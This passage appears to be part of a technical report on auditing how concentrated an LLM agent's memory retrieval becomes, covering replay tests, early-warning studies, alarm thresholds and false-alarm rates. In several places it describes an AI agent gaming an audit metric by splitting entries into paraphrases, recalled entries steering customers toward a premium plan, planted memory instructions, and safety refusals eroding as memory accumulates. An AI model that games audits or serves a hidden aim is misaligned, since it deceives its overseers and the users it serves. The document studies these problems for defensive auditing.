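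Another possible remedy is to let credit fade with age. When Anand and colleagues tried this, recall was 0.28 points lower overall than with unfading feedback, and 5.92 points lower on questions that needed several memories. They attribute this to the fact that a memory may go unused for ten sessions and then become essential. Fading credit can therefore reduce concentration but make the agent perform worse.

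### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can push the same entry up the list, so an auditor needs comparisons that change one thing at a time.

| Comparison | What stays the same | Cause it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the logged queries with reinforcement off | Queries, entries, embedding model | Retrieval reinforcement |
| Replay them with another embedding model, reinforcement off in both runs | Queries, entries, other scoring rules | Hubs and other effects of the embedding |
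| Run equal numbers of queries on each topic, reinforcement off | Entries, embedding model, number of queries | Skewed demand between topics |
| Retrieve at random | Number of queries, *k*, dates of entries | Chance and differences in age |

The replay with reinforcement off is the most informative for a system that rewards past retrieval. It takes four steps:

1. Restore a copy of the store as it was at the start of the period.
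2. Run the logged queries in order, adding, editing and deleting entries at the times when the agent did so.
3. Check that the normal scoring rule reproduces the original retrieval counts.
4. Repeat the run with every score unaffected by earlier retrievals.

The third step guards against an incomplete log. If the normal rule can't reproduce the original counts, a change in the fourth step could come from missing data. In the fourth step, for the rule in Park and colleagues' simulated town, one could measure recency from when the agent wrote each entry instead of from its last retrieval. Removing the recency term altogether would change two things at once, because it would also remove the preference for new entries.

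If the leading entry in the ten-entry store falls from 40 retrievals to 25 in the replay, reinforcement accounts for 15 of its retrievals. If it then falls from 25 to 12 under a different embedding model, the first model's geometry probably explains much of what remained. But the second model might be worse at finding relevant entries, so the auditor should also read the queries that retrieved the entry. An entry about a peanut allergy that comes up for 25 food orders reflects demand, but it is probably a hub if it comes up for questions about train times and tax forms.

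The separate effects of being a hub and of reinforcement may not add up to the total concentration. Being a hub may give an entry a few early retrievals, which reinforcement then multiplies. Switching off either cause could remove the same ten retrievals, so adding the two effects would count them twice. Running all four combinations, with each cause on or off, would show how much of the concentration depends on both acting together.

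Replaying logged queries also misses the effect of recall on later queries. An agent that recalls an entry about train travel may look up more trains, and its next query will then favour the same entry. The replay keeps that query fixed, so the retrieval is attributed to demand rather than to the earlier recall. Including this effect would require rerunning the agent from the start and letting it form its own queries.

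Song and Cai found a related difference between live runs and replays when they compared wordy and compact formats for memories in the prompt. In live runs with their controller, the tail errors were 0.856 and 0.805. When they replayed the same sequence of states with the same retrieved memories, the gap between the formats shrank to at most 0.0004. The format had apparently changed which states the agent visited, and this accounted for nearly all of the difference in error. The replay kept the retrieved memories fixed, so it didn't test reinforcement, but comparing live runs with replays could. If switching reinforcement off reduces concentration much more in live runs than in replays, the agent's recall is also affecting its queries. Each setting needs several live runs because results vary by chance.

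## Do concentration metrics warn that an agent is going wrong?

If an entry that an agent recalls constantly is wrong, it can do a lot of damage, because agents tend to copy what they retrieve and can repeat the mistake across many tasks. Song and Cai's tail error measures a different problem, which is mistakes in rarely visited states.

### How errors spread through memory

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) named this copying tendency experience-following. They tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path and one identifies network attacks. Each agent stores past tasks with its own answers and retrieves one to four similar tasks, with their answers, as examples for the next task. As the stores grew, new tasks resembled the retrieved ones more closely, and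 the agents' answers grew closer to the stored answers.

The effect of this depends on which answers the agent stores:

| Rule for adding entries | Health records: accuracy | Driving: success rate | Network attacks: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing to the initial store | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Add every answer | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Add answers that a language model approves | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
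| Add answers that pass a check against the known solution | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

For the first two agents, storing everything was clearly worse than storing nothing new. In the driving test, the researchers kept the retrieved examples the same but replaced the stored answers with correct ones. When the agent stored everything, the gap between the two versions widened over time, which suggests that old errors were causing new ones.

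None of this measured concentration, but two deletion rules used retrieval counts. Under the strict rule for adding entries, deleting entries that had not been used recently cut the health-record store from 1,012 entries to 302 without reducing accuracy. Deleting entries that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results raised accuracy from 38.89% to 42.65%. A high count alone did not trigger this second kind of deletion, because the resulting answers also had to be poor. When a language model judged the answers instead, the same rule lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08%.

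A dominant entry can also become harmful without any change in the retrieval log. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models complete a task with a tool and then silently changed the tool, for example by reversing a priority scale. When the documentation didn't explain the new values, agents with outdated experience succeeded in 23% of tasks, compared with 63% for agents without experience and 100% for agents with valid experience. The agents with outdated experience always tried the old meaning first. In this test the earlier task was still in the conversation, but the failure also occurred with memory files and retrieved notes. If an agent kept recalling an outdated note as often as before, every concentration measure would stay the same.

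Retrieval share also doesn't capture how much an agent trusts an entry. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) models an entry's influence as its probability of retrieval multiplied by the agent's trust in it. Agents that grade their own work often give wrong answers good grades. If an agent gives twice as much weight to memories marked as successes, a good grade doubles a wrong memory's influence, even if the system retrieves by similarity alone and the memory's retrieval share stays the same.

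Errors can even make recall look more evenly spread. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes error propagation, in which an existing error affects behaviour, from error reproduction, in which the agent writes the error into a new entry. Reproduction, like other duplication, could lower the top share while the error gains influence.

### Safety as memory accumulates

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary memories make agents less safe over time, without any attacker. Simulated office assistants worked through about 4,000 messages for a medical practice and another 4,000 for a university registrar, as well as real emails from Enron. Every 200 messages, the researchers froze the memory and gave the assistant the same 40 test messages, once with the memory and once without. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if it occurred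 with the memory but not without it, and if they could trace it to a retrieved entry. An example would be answering a diabetic patient with details from another patient's records.

Violation rates generally rose as memory accumulated. On the two simulated message streams, they reached about 30–50% for designs that search widely through old entries, but mostly stayed at 10–20% for a short-term memory. These figures are not estimates of everyday risk, because the stress-test messages had already caused a violation in a pilot run and the automatic judge was too strict. A human review confirmed only 81 of the 161 cases the judge had labelled memory-induced.

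The short-term memory returns the same few recent messages whatever the query. If the older messages count as part of the store, this is the most concentrated recall possible over a fixed set of test messages. Yet this design was among the safest. Al-Tawaha and colleagues attribute this to wider searches being more likely to bring up information from the wrong context. The comparison shows that a high concentration score can accompany a low risk. It doesn't show that concentration protects an agent, because the designs differ in other ways too.

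A second experiment used coding assistants that keep their memory in text files. Each assistant had written itself a workflow note that could lead it to expose passwords or other credentials. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about other work. Violations became more common in all seven combinations of model and platform, even though the dangerous note made up a smaller share of the memory. The size of the increase is uncertain because there were only 20 test tasks.

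The researchers' best warning system compared the people and details mentioned in the retrieved entries with those in the incoming message. It caught 97–98% of violations before the assistant replied, but judging by the reported scores, only about 40–54% of its alarms were correct. Systems that used only metadata, such as similarity scores and entry ages, were worse at separating safe from unsafe cases, which is another reason to read the leading entries as well as count them.

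### A preregistered test

Gupta and colleagues tested whether memory statistics change before an agent's accuracy declines. They used 805 saved memory stores that Zhang and colleagues released from their work on agents that rewrite their own memories. In those experiments, accuracy often rose and then fell. Recent models show the same pattern on a set of abstract puzzles. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it and fell to 68% by step 400, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% and then fell to 18%. A reliable early warning would let a developer stop memory updates near the peak.

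The stores came from 154 runs with 13 memory methods, on tasks such as simulated shopping and using apps. Before loading the accuracy figures for the saved stores, Gupta and colleagues chose 14 statistics and predicted which way each would move. Their main candidate was the average cosine similarity between entries, which *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) had proposed as a predictor of memory failure. The others included the Gini coefficient and normalised entropy of retrieval over the 50–90 fixed queries.

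To date each change, they used an algorithm called PELT, which splits a series of measurements into stretches with roughly constant values. It adds a split only when the better fit outweighs a penalty that increases with the noise in the series. The first split in the harmful direction is the change point. A statistic's lead is then

lead = (task number at which accuracy drops) − (task number at which the statistic changes)

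A positive lead means that the statistic changed first. Since PELT found few drops in accuracy, Gupta and colleagues also ran a secondary analysis, which replaced the drop with the first checkpoint after peak accuracy. In this invented example, two agents have the same retrieval Gini coefficients:

| Tasks completed | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval Gini, both agents | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
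| Accuracy, agent C | 60% | 61% | 60% | 61% | 52% | 51% |
| Accuracy, agent D | 60% | 61% | 62% | 63% | 62% | 63% |

The Gini coefficient changes at task 150. Agent C's accuracy drops at task 250, so the lead is 100 tasks. But its accuracy first peaks at task 100, so the secondary analysis would use task 150 instead and find no lead. Agent D's accuracy first peaks at task 200, so the secondary analysis would use task 250 and find a lead of 100 tasks, even though accuracy never really drops and there is nothing to warn about.

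In the main analysis, no statistic reliably changed before accuracy dropped. The strongest candidate was the average distance from each entry to its nearest neighbour, which shrank a median of 50 tasks before the drop. Its p-value was 0.0053, but the analysis tested 28 combinations of statistic and data format, so some low p-values would be expected by chance. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.105, above the threshold of 0.05. Average similarity had a median lead of zero.

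### The results for retrieval Gini and entropy

The secondary analysis was more favourable to concentration measures. Gupta and colleagues' appendix gives these results, with ranges that cover three ways of presenting the queries:

| Statistic | Runs compared | Median lead (tasks) | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval Gini coefficient | 9–13 | 92–100 | 0.011 |
| Retrieval entropy | 9–13 | 92–100 | 0.011–0.044 |
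| Distance to nearest neighbour | 51 | 50 | below 0.001 |
| Number of entries (for comparison) | 49 | 50 | not corrected |

The Gini result also passed a stricter correction in all three versions, while entropy passed it in one. Two related measures did not pass even the ordinary correction. One was the overlap between the sets of entries that different queries retrieved. The other was top-hub share, the fraction of links in a network of similar entries that attach to the best-connected entry. (This counts links between entries, so it differs from the share of queries that retrieve a hub.)

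These leads are the best evidence so far that retrieval concentration might give early warning, but it is weak. The number of entries also changed before the peak and is much easier to measure. The Gini coefficient's lead was longer than the entry count's, but it came from far fewer runs, and Gupta and colleagues report no comparison of the two within the same runs.

Growth of the store could also explain the Gini result. Suppose 50 queries each retrieve four entries at random. As the store grows from 50 entries to 200, the expected Gini coefficient rises from about 0.26 to 0.52, and normalised entropy falls. Both changes would look like degradation unless each store were compared with its own random-retrieval baseline.

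### Alarms on new runs

Gupta and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether an agent's accuracy would soon fall below that of the same agent without memory. They applied these classifiers, unchanged, to new runs of up to 5,000 crafting tasks in a simulated world called PropWorld.

| | Decisions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Size-limited stores with no collapse | 480 | 273 (56.9%) |
| Checkpoints at which the agent solved no tasks | 72 | 13 (18%) |

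The alarms went off more often when nothing was visibly wrong than after the agent had failed completely. An auditor who relied on them would waste time and still miss most failures.

The classifiers did poorly, but this is little evidence about retrieval Gini or entropy, because PropWorld had no retrieval statistics for them to use. The only collapse happened because one agent put its whole store into every prompt, and the store outgrew the model's limit of 272,000 tokens between tasks 2,000 and 2,250. A straight line through the first two token counts predicted the overflow to within about 50 tasks. Before the overflow, the agent had been solving only two to four of the 50 test tasks, so its score could not drop much. Some of the false alarms may have marked real but milder declines. The researchers could not rule this out with one task order per run.

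### How much the null result rules out

The main analysis could easily have missed a real effect. PELT found both change points in at most 18 runs for any statistic, and for some statistics it found both in no runs. Most of the usable comparisons came from two of the six experimental settings. Gupta and colleagues planned at least 200 queries per store but could not generate that many, so their retrieval statistics were noisier than intended. These statistics are also undefined for methods that put the whole store into the prompt, because those methods select nothing.

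Even so, the study weakens the case for using concentration as a general alarm. If a rising Gini coefficient reliably preceded failure across many kinds of memory, the main analysis would probably have shown it more clearly. To detect falling accuracy, a developer would do better to rerun a fixed set of test tasks, which measures accuracy directly.

The test provides almost no evidence about changes in an agent's aims, because it measured accuracy on held-out tasks. An agent's behaviour can become less safe in ways that such tasks don't measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent's refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45% after it accumulated memories, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A drop in refusals doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has a new aim, but a test of ordinary coding ability could miss either change. Similarly, a customer-service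 agent could process every refund correctly while its most frequently recalled entries led it to push the premium plan. Its accuracy would not drop, so Gupta and colleagues' main analysis would have no decline to compare with a rise in concentration.

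## How could an audit threshold be set?

As of December 2026, no standard or published threshold for retrieval concentration appears to exist. Agent memory providers do recommend alarms, but on other quantities. AWS's *AGENTREL08-BP04 Track agent memory utilization metrics* advises developers to set an alarm at 80% of the model's context window, so that the agent summarises or prunes before it runs out of room. It also recommends tracking response times, errors and memory growth rate. AWS's memory dashboard counts requests and extracted records. Szarzynski (2026), in *AI Agent Memory Observability*, a blog post from the memory company Hyperspell, suggests an alert when the share of queries that find relevant memories stays below 70% for four hours, or when more than 20% of queries find none.

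The closest thing to a concentration threshold is a limit on coverage. *Bank health & utilization*, a design page for the open-source memory framework Astrocyte, sets the healthy range at fewer than 70% of memories unrecalled over the past 30 days. The framework also lists the most recalled memories but sets no limit on how often one may be recalled. The coverage limit depends on traffic, since an agent with 5,000 entries and only 200 queries a month at *k* = 5 would fail it whatever it retrieved.

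### Why one Gini cutoff can't fit every store

Suppose an auditor flags every store with a Gini coefficient above 0.6. If an agent makes 1,000 random retrievals a month, its store would score about 0.25 with 200 entries but 0.67 with 2,000, so the auditor would flag the store just because it grew. The auditor could never flag a ten-entry store with *k* = 5, because its highest possible score is 0.5.

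The coefficient also rose with size in Song and Cai's simulations. A cutoff is therefore more useful when it applies to the difference between a store's score and its expected score.

### An audit in six steps

1. Fix the unit of counting, the period and *k*.
2. Choose one measure for the alarm, and compute several others to help interpret it.
3. Replay the period's queries with retrieval reinforcement switched off.
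4. Subtract the replay's score from the live score, and put an interval around the difference.
5. Compare the difference with a limit, and with its own value at earlier audits.
6. If there is an alarm, read the dominant entries and the queries that retrieved them.

A suitable threshold depends on the unit in which memory is stored. Hu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents*, split the same ten long conversations into 5,882 single turns, then into larger blocks, and finally into 272 whole sessions. With ten units retrieved per question, recall of the required evidence was 51.94% for turns and 88.91% for sessions. Concentration scores would also change, because a hundred questions make 1,000 retrievals, which can reach at most 17% of the turns but could reach every session. If a developer changes how the agent divides its notes, the auditor has to recompute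 the scores for earlier periods or start a new series.

Choosing one alarm measure in advance limits false alarms. If five measures each have a 1% false-alarm rate and any of them can trigger an alarm, the combined rate can be as high as 5%. The most direct measure for detecting an entry that works like a standing instruction is the share of prompts that retrieve the most frequently retrieved entry.

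As an invented example, suppose the replay without reinforcement gives the ten entries in the store counts of 25, 18, 14, 11, 9, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 1.

| Measure | Live | Replay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading entry's share of prompts | 80% | 50% | +30 points |
| Top-3 share | 72% | 57% | +15 points |
| Gini coefficient | 0.544 | 0.382 | +0.162 |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman index | 0.230 | 0.148 | +0.082 |
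| Effective number, order 1 | 5.9 | 7.9 | −2.0 |
| Coverage | 90% | 100% | −10 points |

The replay used earlier to separate causes makes a good baseline because users' demands and the embedding model affect both it and the live run. Here the same entry has the highest count in both runs. If different entries did, the auditor should still compare the highest count in each run. Comparing the live leader's count with that same entry's count in the replay would exaggerate the difference, because the entry was chosen for its high live count.

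However, this baseline has a serious gap. If an attacker plants an entry whose vector lies close to many queries, the entry will dominate both runs and the difference will be zero. The difference will also be zero for any system without reinforcement. An auditor should therefore track the live score over time as well as the difference.

#### The interval

A bootstrap shows how much the result depends on which sessions fell in the period. Suppose the 50 queries came from ten sessions of five queries each. The auditor draws ten sessions at random with replacement, computes the difference between the two runs for those sessions, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval.

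The leading entry appeared in 15 more prompts live than in the replay. Suppose six sessions accounted for 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 of these, and the other four for none. Resampling whole sessions then gives an interval of roughly 10 to 50 points around the 30-point difference. Resampling single queries would give about 16 to 44 points, which is too narrow because queries in the same session tend to resemble each other. Hu and colleagues resample whole conversations for their LoCoMo results, also with 10,000 draws.

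Even the wider interval omits the effect of early chance retrievals. In a store with reinforcement, these can determine which entries are retrieved most, and resampling finished sessions doesn't rerun that history. Hu and colleagues repeated some of their tests over 50 orderings of the questions. An auditor could also replay the sessions in several orders, provided no session depends on entries that a later one wrote.

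### Four sources for a cutoff

#### Healthy runs

A developer with many agents could audit those it believes to be healthy and set the limit at a high percentile of their results. This takes many runs. If the limit is the highest of 99 healthy results, another healthy agent has on average a 1% chance of exceeding it. If it is the highest of only 20, the average chance is nearly 5%, and there is a 12% chance that the actual false-alarm rate is above 10%.

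Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, calculated how too little data affects a related test, which decides when an agent may rely on a stored answer instead of reasoning afresh. The test was supposed to have at most a 5% chance of approving a memory that was no better than fresh reasoning. In one setting, that chance rose to 34% when the agent's normal accuracy was estimated from 20 runs, and was still 25% with 100 runs and 8% with 1,000. The test checks each memory repeatedly, so a slightly wrong limit has many chances to cause an error, and the same is true of regular audits.

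The healthy runs must also resemble the agent under audit in store size, *k* and type of work. When Gupta and colleagues moved their classifiers to a new setting, more than half of the decisions on stable stores were false alarms.

#### The agent's own history

A control chart, which factories use to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment, can compare an agent with its own past. Suppose the ten-entry agent's difference in prompt share had a mean of 6.5 points and a standard deviation of 2.4 points over the previous 12 months. A common limit is the mean plus three standard deviations, or 13.7 points. This month's difference of 30 points is far above that limit.

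The lower end of the bootstrap interval, about 10 points, is below the limit, but this doesn't invalidate the alarm. The limit already allows for ordinary variation between months, so requiring the whole interval to exceed it would count much of that variation twice. The interval is more useful for checking whether the difference is above zero.

A slow rise can stay under the limit for a long time. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses:

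*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + (*x*ₜ − 6.5)/2.4 − 0.5)

where *x*ₜ is the difference in month *t*. Subtracting 0.5 makes the sum drift back towards zero in normal months. In this invented series, no month reaches 13.7 points, but the sum passes an alarm level of 5 in the fifth month.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in prompt share (points) | 8 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 5.6 |

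With a lower alarm level, audits detect changes sooner but produce more false alarms. If the monthly values are independent and follow a bell curve, a level of 4 gives a false alarm about once every 340 audits, and detecting a lasting rise of one standard deviation takes about eight audits. With a level of 5, a false alarm occurs about once every 940 audits, and detection takes about ten audits.

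Many memory systems already contain something like this chart. Some keep a counter for each memory that moves one way when the memory helps and the other way when it fails. Zhou and colleagues prove that such a counter is a CUSUM if it has a fixed limit on the healthy side. They also show that weighting successes and failures equally is a poor choice. For a memory that normally fails 5% of the time, equal weights suit detecting a jump to 95%. If the failure rate rises only to 25%, successes still outnumber failures and keep pushing the counter back. Weighting failures seven times as heavily as successes detected that change in 41 uses, 5.7 times faster than equal weights with a similar rate of false alarms.

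Counters with no limit on the healthy side are worse at catching a decline, because a long run of successes builds up credit that later failures must first cancel. In a test on questions about changing facts, counters modelled on two existing systems left about half of 156 outdated memories in use at the end. A rule with weights based on the expected failure rates left 2% in use. An auditor should therefore decide what size of change is worth catching before charting concentration, and stop good months from building up credit.

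A chart can't reveal a problem that was there from the start, because the normal range already includes it. The limits also need to stay fixed for a while, because if the auditor recalculates them every month from the latest data, a slow rise in concentration will raise them too.

#### Random retrieval

Simulated random retrieval requires no history, so an auditor can use it on a new agent. For the ten-entry store, the Gini coefficient is about 0.15 under random retrieval, 0.382 in the replay and 0.544 in live use.

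Almost any useful memory system will exceed the random score, because some entries are relevant more often than others, so exceeding it can't be grounds for an alarm. The comparison is more useful for avoiding conclusions drawn from too little data. If a store's score lies within the range that random simulations produce, the log is not good evidence that the agent favours any entry.

#### A convention

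Regulators sometimes choose a round number and apply it to everyone. The best-known example for concentration is the US rule on mergers, set out in the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. Antitrust agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the Herfindahl–Hirschman index by more than 100 and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The guideline calculates the index from percentages instead of fractions, so 1,800 corresponds to 0.18 on the scale used here. Companies can try to rebut the presumption with other evidence.

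The rule comes from the 2023 Merger Guidelines, which Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still cites in a review of the third quarter of 2026. *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025) reports that the head of the Federal Trade Commission decided to keep the guidelines partly for stability.

The agencies used thresholds of 1,800 and 100 from 1982, raised them to 2,500 and 200 in 2010 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and returned to the original ones in 2023. *Guideline 1* attributes the return to experience and evidence since 2010, but doesn't present that evidence. A market of five equal firms has an index of 2,000, so it counted as highly concentrated in 2009 and 2024 but not in 2011.

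These numbers would make little sense for agent memory. No entry's share can exceed 1/*k*, so the index can't exceed 10,000/*k*. With *k* = 6, an agent that put the same six entries in every prompt would score 1,667 and pass. With *k* = 4 or more, no entry could reach the 30% limit.

The form of the rule is more useful than its numbers. It requires both a high level and a rise, so it would not keep flagging an assistant that has always recalled its user's peanut allergy. Under this rule, a high score is a reason to look for an explanation, not proof of harm. For the ten-entry agent, a comparable rule might call for an urgent review if the difference exceeds 13.7 points and has risen by at least 10 points since the last audit. An auditor would read the entries of an agent with a high but stable level once, and again only if a leading entry changed. The first reading is necessary because a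 rule that requires a rise would miss an agent whose memory was bad from the beginning.

| Source of the cutoff | What it requires | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile of healthy runs | About 100 comparable runs for a 1% false-alarm rate | New agents of a familiar type | Some "healthy" runs may not be |
| Control chart | A stable past period for the same agent | Detecting change | Treats an old problem as normal |
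| Random retrieval | Store size, *k*, number of queries and entry dates | Ruling out chance | Nearly every useful agent exceeds it |
| Convention | Agreement on a number | Comparing many developers by one rule | The number may have little evidence behind it |

For most developers, a control chart is probably the best way to set the alarm threshold, with random retrieval as a baseline to check for the effects of sample size. A conventional threshold would be premature until someone has measured how often harmful and harmless stores exceed a given level.

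### How many alarms would be true?

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms if the problem is rare. Suppose a company audits 1,000 agents, one of which has a harmful entry dominating its recall. The audit detects such an agent 80% of the time and gives a false alarm for 1% of the others. On average, the audit produces 0.8 true alarms and about 10 false ones (999 × 0.01), so about 7% of alarms are true.

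Szarzynski recommends alerting on lasting changes instead of brief dips. Requiring an alarm in two audits in a row removes nearly all false alarms caused by random noise. But a user who has started planning a wedding may ask about it for months, and the entry with the date will dominate retrievals in every audit, so the rule would not prevent that false alarm.

| 1,000 agents | Affected agents | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
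|---|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 7% |
| Two alarms in a row, false alarms independent | 1 | 0.64 | 0.1 | 86% |
| Two alarms in a row, half of false alarms persist | 1 | 0.64 | 5 | 11% |
| One audit after an attack that affected 5% of agents | 50 | 40 | 9.5 | 81% |

The last row suggests that concentration alarms are most useful when there is already reason for suspicion, for instance if many agents have read a web page known to contain planted instructions. The 80% and 1% rates are assumptions, as nobody has measured them for concentration alarms, and 80% seems high given the weak results on early warning.

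Checking every entry separately would cause many more false alarms. With a 1% error rate per entry, a store of 5,000 harmless entries would produce about 50. The auditor should therefore fix the false-alarm rate for the whole store and then work out what the test can still detect. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) takes a similar approach to a related decision, whether an agent should get a reminder from its memory without asking for one. It notes that whether any stored item is relevant depends on the size of the store, and it analyses the hit rate that remains when the false-alarm rate is held fixed.

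Auditors can choose the false-alarm rate based on how much time staff have for reading. If staff can review the leading entries of five agents a week, a weekly audit of 1,000 agents can have a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.5%.

### What a wrong response costs

A false alarm does little harm if someone reads a few entries and closes the case, but it does more if the system automatically ranks the dominant entry lower.

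Hu and colleagues measured this cost on 1,527 LoCoMo questions, with a keyword search that retrieved ten conversation turns for each. Their system multiplies an entry's score by

1 − 0.5 × *n*/(*n* + 3)

where *n* is the number of times the system has marked the entry for suppression. In one experiment they set *n* artificially, either for the retrieved turns that did not contain the required evidence or for those that did. Without any suppression, recall was 51.94%.

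| *n* | Score multiplied by | Recall after suppressing unhelpful turns | Recall after suppressing useful turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | +2.10 points | −6.17 points |
| 4 | 0.71 | +4.29 points | −15.40 points |
| 32 | 0.54 | +5.35 points | −29.86 points |

Suppressing useful turns lowered recall about three to six times as much as suppressing unhelpful ones raised it. Automatic suppression therefore raises recall on average only when the fraction of suppressed entries that are unhelpful exceeds loss / (loss + gain), where loss is the recall lost by suppressing a useful entry and gain is the recall gained by suppressing an unhelpful one. The estimated threshold is 75% for the mildest penalty in the table and 85% for the strongest. If only 7% of alarms are true and most of the others concern useful entries, suppressing the leading entry after every alarm would lower recall.

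This is a rough guide, because the experiment suppressed all the turns of one kind for a question at once, and recall doesn't measure safety. An entry that tells the agent to send passwords to a stranger could do far more harm than a forgotten fact, so a developer may reasonably block it on weaker evidence. That evidence would come from the entry's text, not its retrieval count.

A general penalty on popular entries gives mixed results. Hu and colleagues tested a rule that penalises every retrieved entry a little more each time. It raised recall from 51.94% to 53.41% in the keyword system on LoCoMo. On GroupMem, a set of questions about workplace chats, it lowered accuracy in three of five memory systems, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. A trained model that chose which entries to penalise raised answer scores in all 15 combinations of system and benchmark. Most of these differences are small and come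 without confidence intervals, but they fit the way Hu and colleagues break down the risk from an entry:

risk = P(retrieved) × P(does not help, given that it was retrieved)

A concentration measure gives information only about the first factor.

Permanently switching off reinforcement could also make the agent perform worse. *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that strengthens or weakens the links between memories after using them, which consistently improved performance in the paper's tests. A large difference between the live run and the replay may therefore mean that the agent has learned which memories are useful.

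It makes sense to start with steps that take little effort and are easy to undo. An auditor can read the leading entry, find out which session or tool call produced it, and run the agent on a copy of the store with and without that entry. If the entry still looks suspicious, the developer can keep it out of prompts without deleting it, then restore it if the agent's work gets worse.

### When the number becomes a target

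A published limit would give developers a reason to lower the score by whatever means is easiest. Suppose the ten-entry agent's developer replaces the leading entry with four paraphrases that split its 40 retrievals equally. If no prompt contains two of them, the same advice still appears in 80% of prompts, but the Gini coefficient falls from 0.544 to 0.354, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index falls from 0.230 to 0.110, and the highest prompt share of any single entry falls from 80% to 40%.

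Other changes would work as well:

- Moving the leading entry into the agent's permanent instructions removes it from the retrieval log, although it now appears in every prompt.
- Raising *k* from 2 to 5 and filling the new places with other entries cuts the leading entry's retrieval share from 40% to 16%. Its share of prompts stays at 80%.
- Tuning the system to a published set of test queries improves the audit result without necessarily changing what users get.

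A team that tries several settings and keeps the one with the best dashboard results could end up with the four paraphrases by accident. An agent that manages its own memory might do the same if it were instructed to keep the score low.

An auditor can block the simpler ways of evading the limit by grouping near-identical entries, counting permanent text as an entry that appears in every prompt, and measuring the share of prompts an entry appears in instead of its share of retrievals. Drawing new test queries for each audit makes it harder to tune the memory store to the test. Developers also have less to gain from disguising entries if crossing the limit only leads the auditor to read them, with no automatic penalty.

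## Can an even spread over topics hide concentration on one aim?

It can, even when every count is correct and the auditor groups near-identical entries. The customer-service agent that promotes a premium plan is an example.

### Four even topics, one aim

Suppose the agent's store holds 12 entries, three on each of four topics. Over a month, the agent handles 120 queries and retrieves two entries for each (*k* = 2), for a total of 240 retrievals. On every topic, the most retrieved entry promotes the premium plan, and the other two help solve the customer's problem.

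| Topic | Retrievals of the entry that promotes the plan | Retrievals of the other two entries | Topic's share of all retrievals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 40 | 10 and 10 | 25% |
| Technical support | 40 | 10 and 10 | 25% |
| Account details | 40 | 10 and 10 | 25% |
| Deliveries | 40 | 10 and 10 | 25% |

The retrievals are spread evenly over four topics, so topic entropy is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, the highest possible for four topics. But 160 of the 240 retrievals, or 67%, serve a single aim, which a chart of topics would not show. Entries with that aim appear in at least 67% of prompts and could appear in every one, depending on how often two of them share a prompt.

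Now suppose the agent replaces each of the four leading entries with four paraphrases, and each paraphrase gets 10 retrievals.

| | Original store | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the store | 12 | 24 |
| Topic entropy | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Gini coefficient of entries | 0.33 | 0 |
| Highest prompt share of any entry | 33% | 8% |
| Premium-plan aim's share of retrievals | 67% | 67% |
| Premium-plan aim's share of stored entries | 33% | 67% |

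After the split, retrievals are spread perfectly evenly over both topics and entries, but the aim still receives 67% of them. The last row shows that entries serving the aim made up a third of the original store and now make up two-thirds, which matches their share of retrievals. Retrieval therefore no longer favours the aim, and the imbalance is now in what the agent writes to the store.

A comparison with random retrieval wouldn't reveal the concentration, because random retrieval from this store would also return entries serving the aim 67% of the time. Replaying the queries with reinforcement switched off has the same weakness, since the replay uses the same store. Grouping the paraphrases would bring the Gini coefficient back to 0.33, but that figure didn't reveal the aim before. An auditor would have to count how often the agent writes entries for each aim as well as how often it recalls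 them.

Agents can drift into this state even when no one is trying to evade an audit. The repeated desk-lamp lessons in Zhang and colleagues' experiments are an example.

### How entropy divides between aims and entries

If every entry serves exactly one aim, the entropy of the retrieval distribution has two parts:

*H*(entry) = *H*(aim) + *H*(entry | aim)

*H*(aim) is the uncertainty about which aim a randomly chosen retrieval serves. *H*(entry | aim) is the uncertainty about which entry was retrieved once the aim is known. It is the average of the entropies within each aim, weighted by each aim's share of retrievals.

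In the original store, the premium-plan aim has four equally used entries (2 bits) and the problem-solving aim has eight (3 bits). The weighted average is (2/3 × 2) + (1/3 × 3), or 2.33 bits. After the split, the premium-plan aim has 16 equally used entries (4 bits), and the average rises to 3.67 bits.

| Bits, rounded | Original store | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| *H*(aim) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| *H*(entry given aim) | 2.33 | 3.67 |
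| *H*(entry) | 3.25 | 4.58 |

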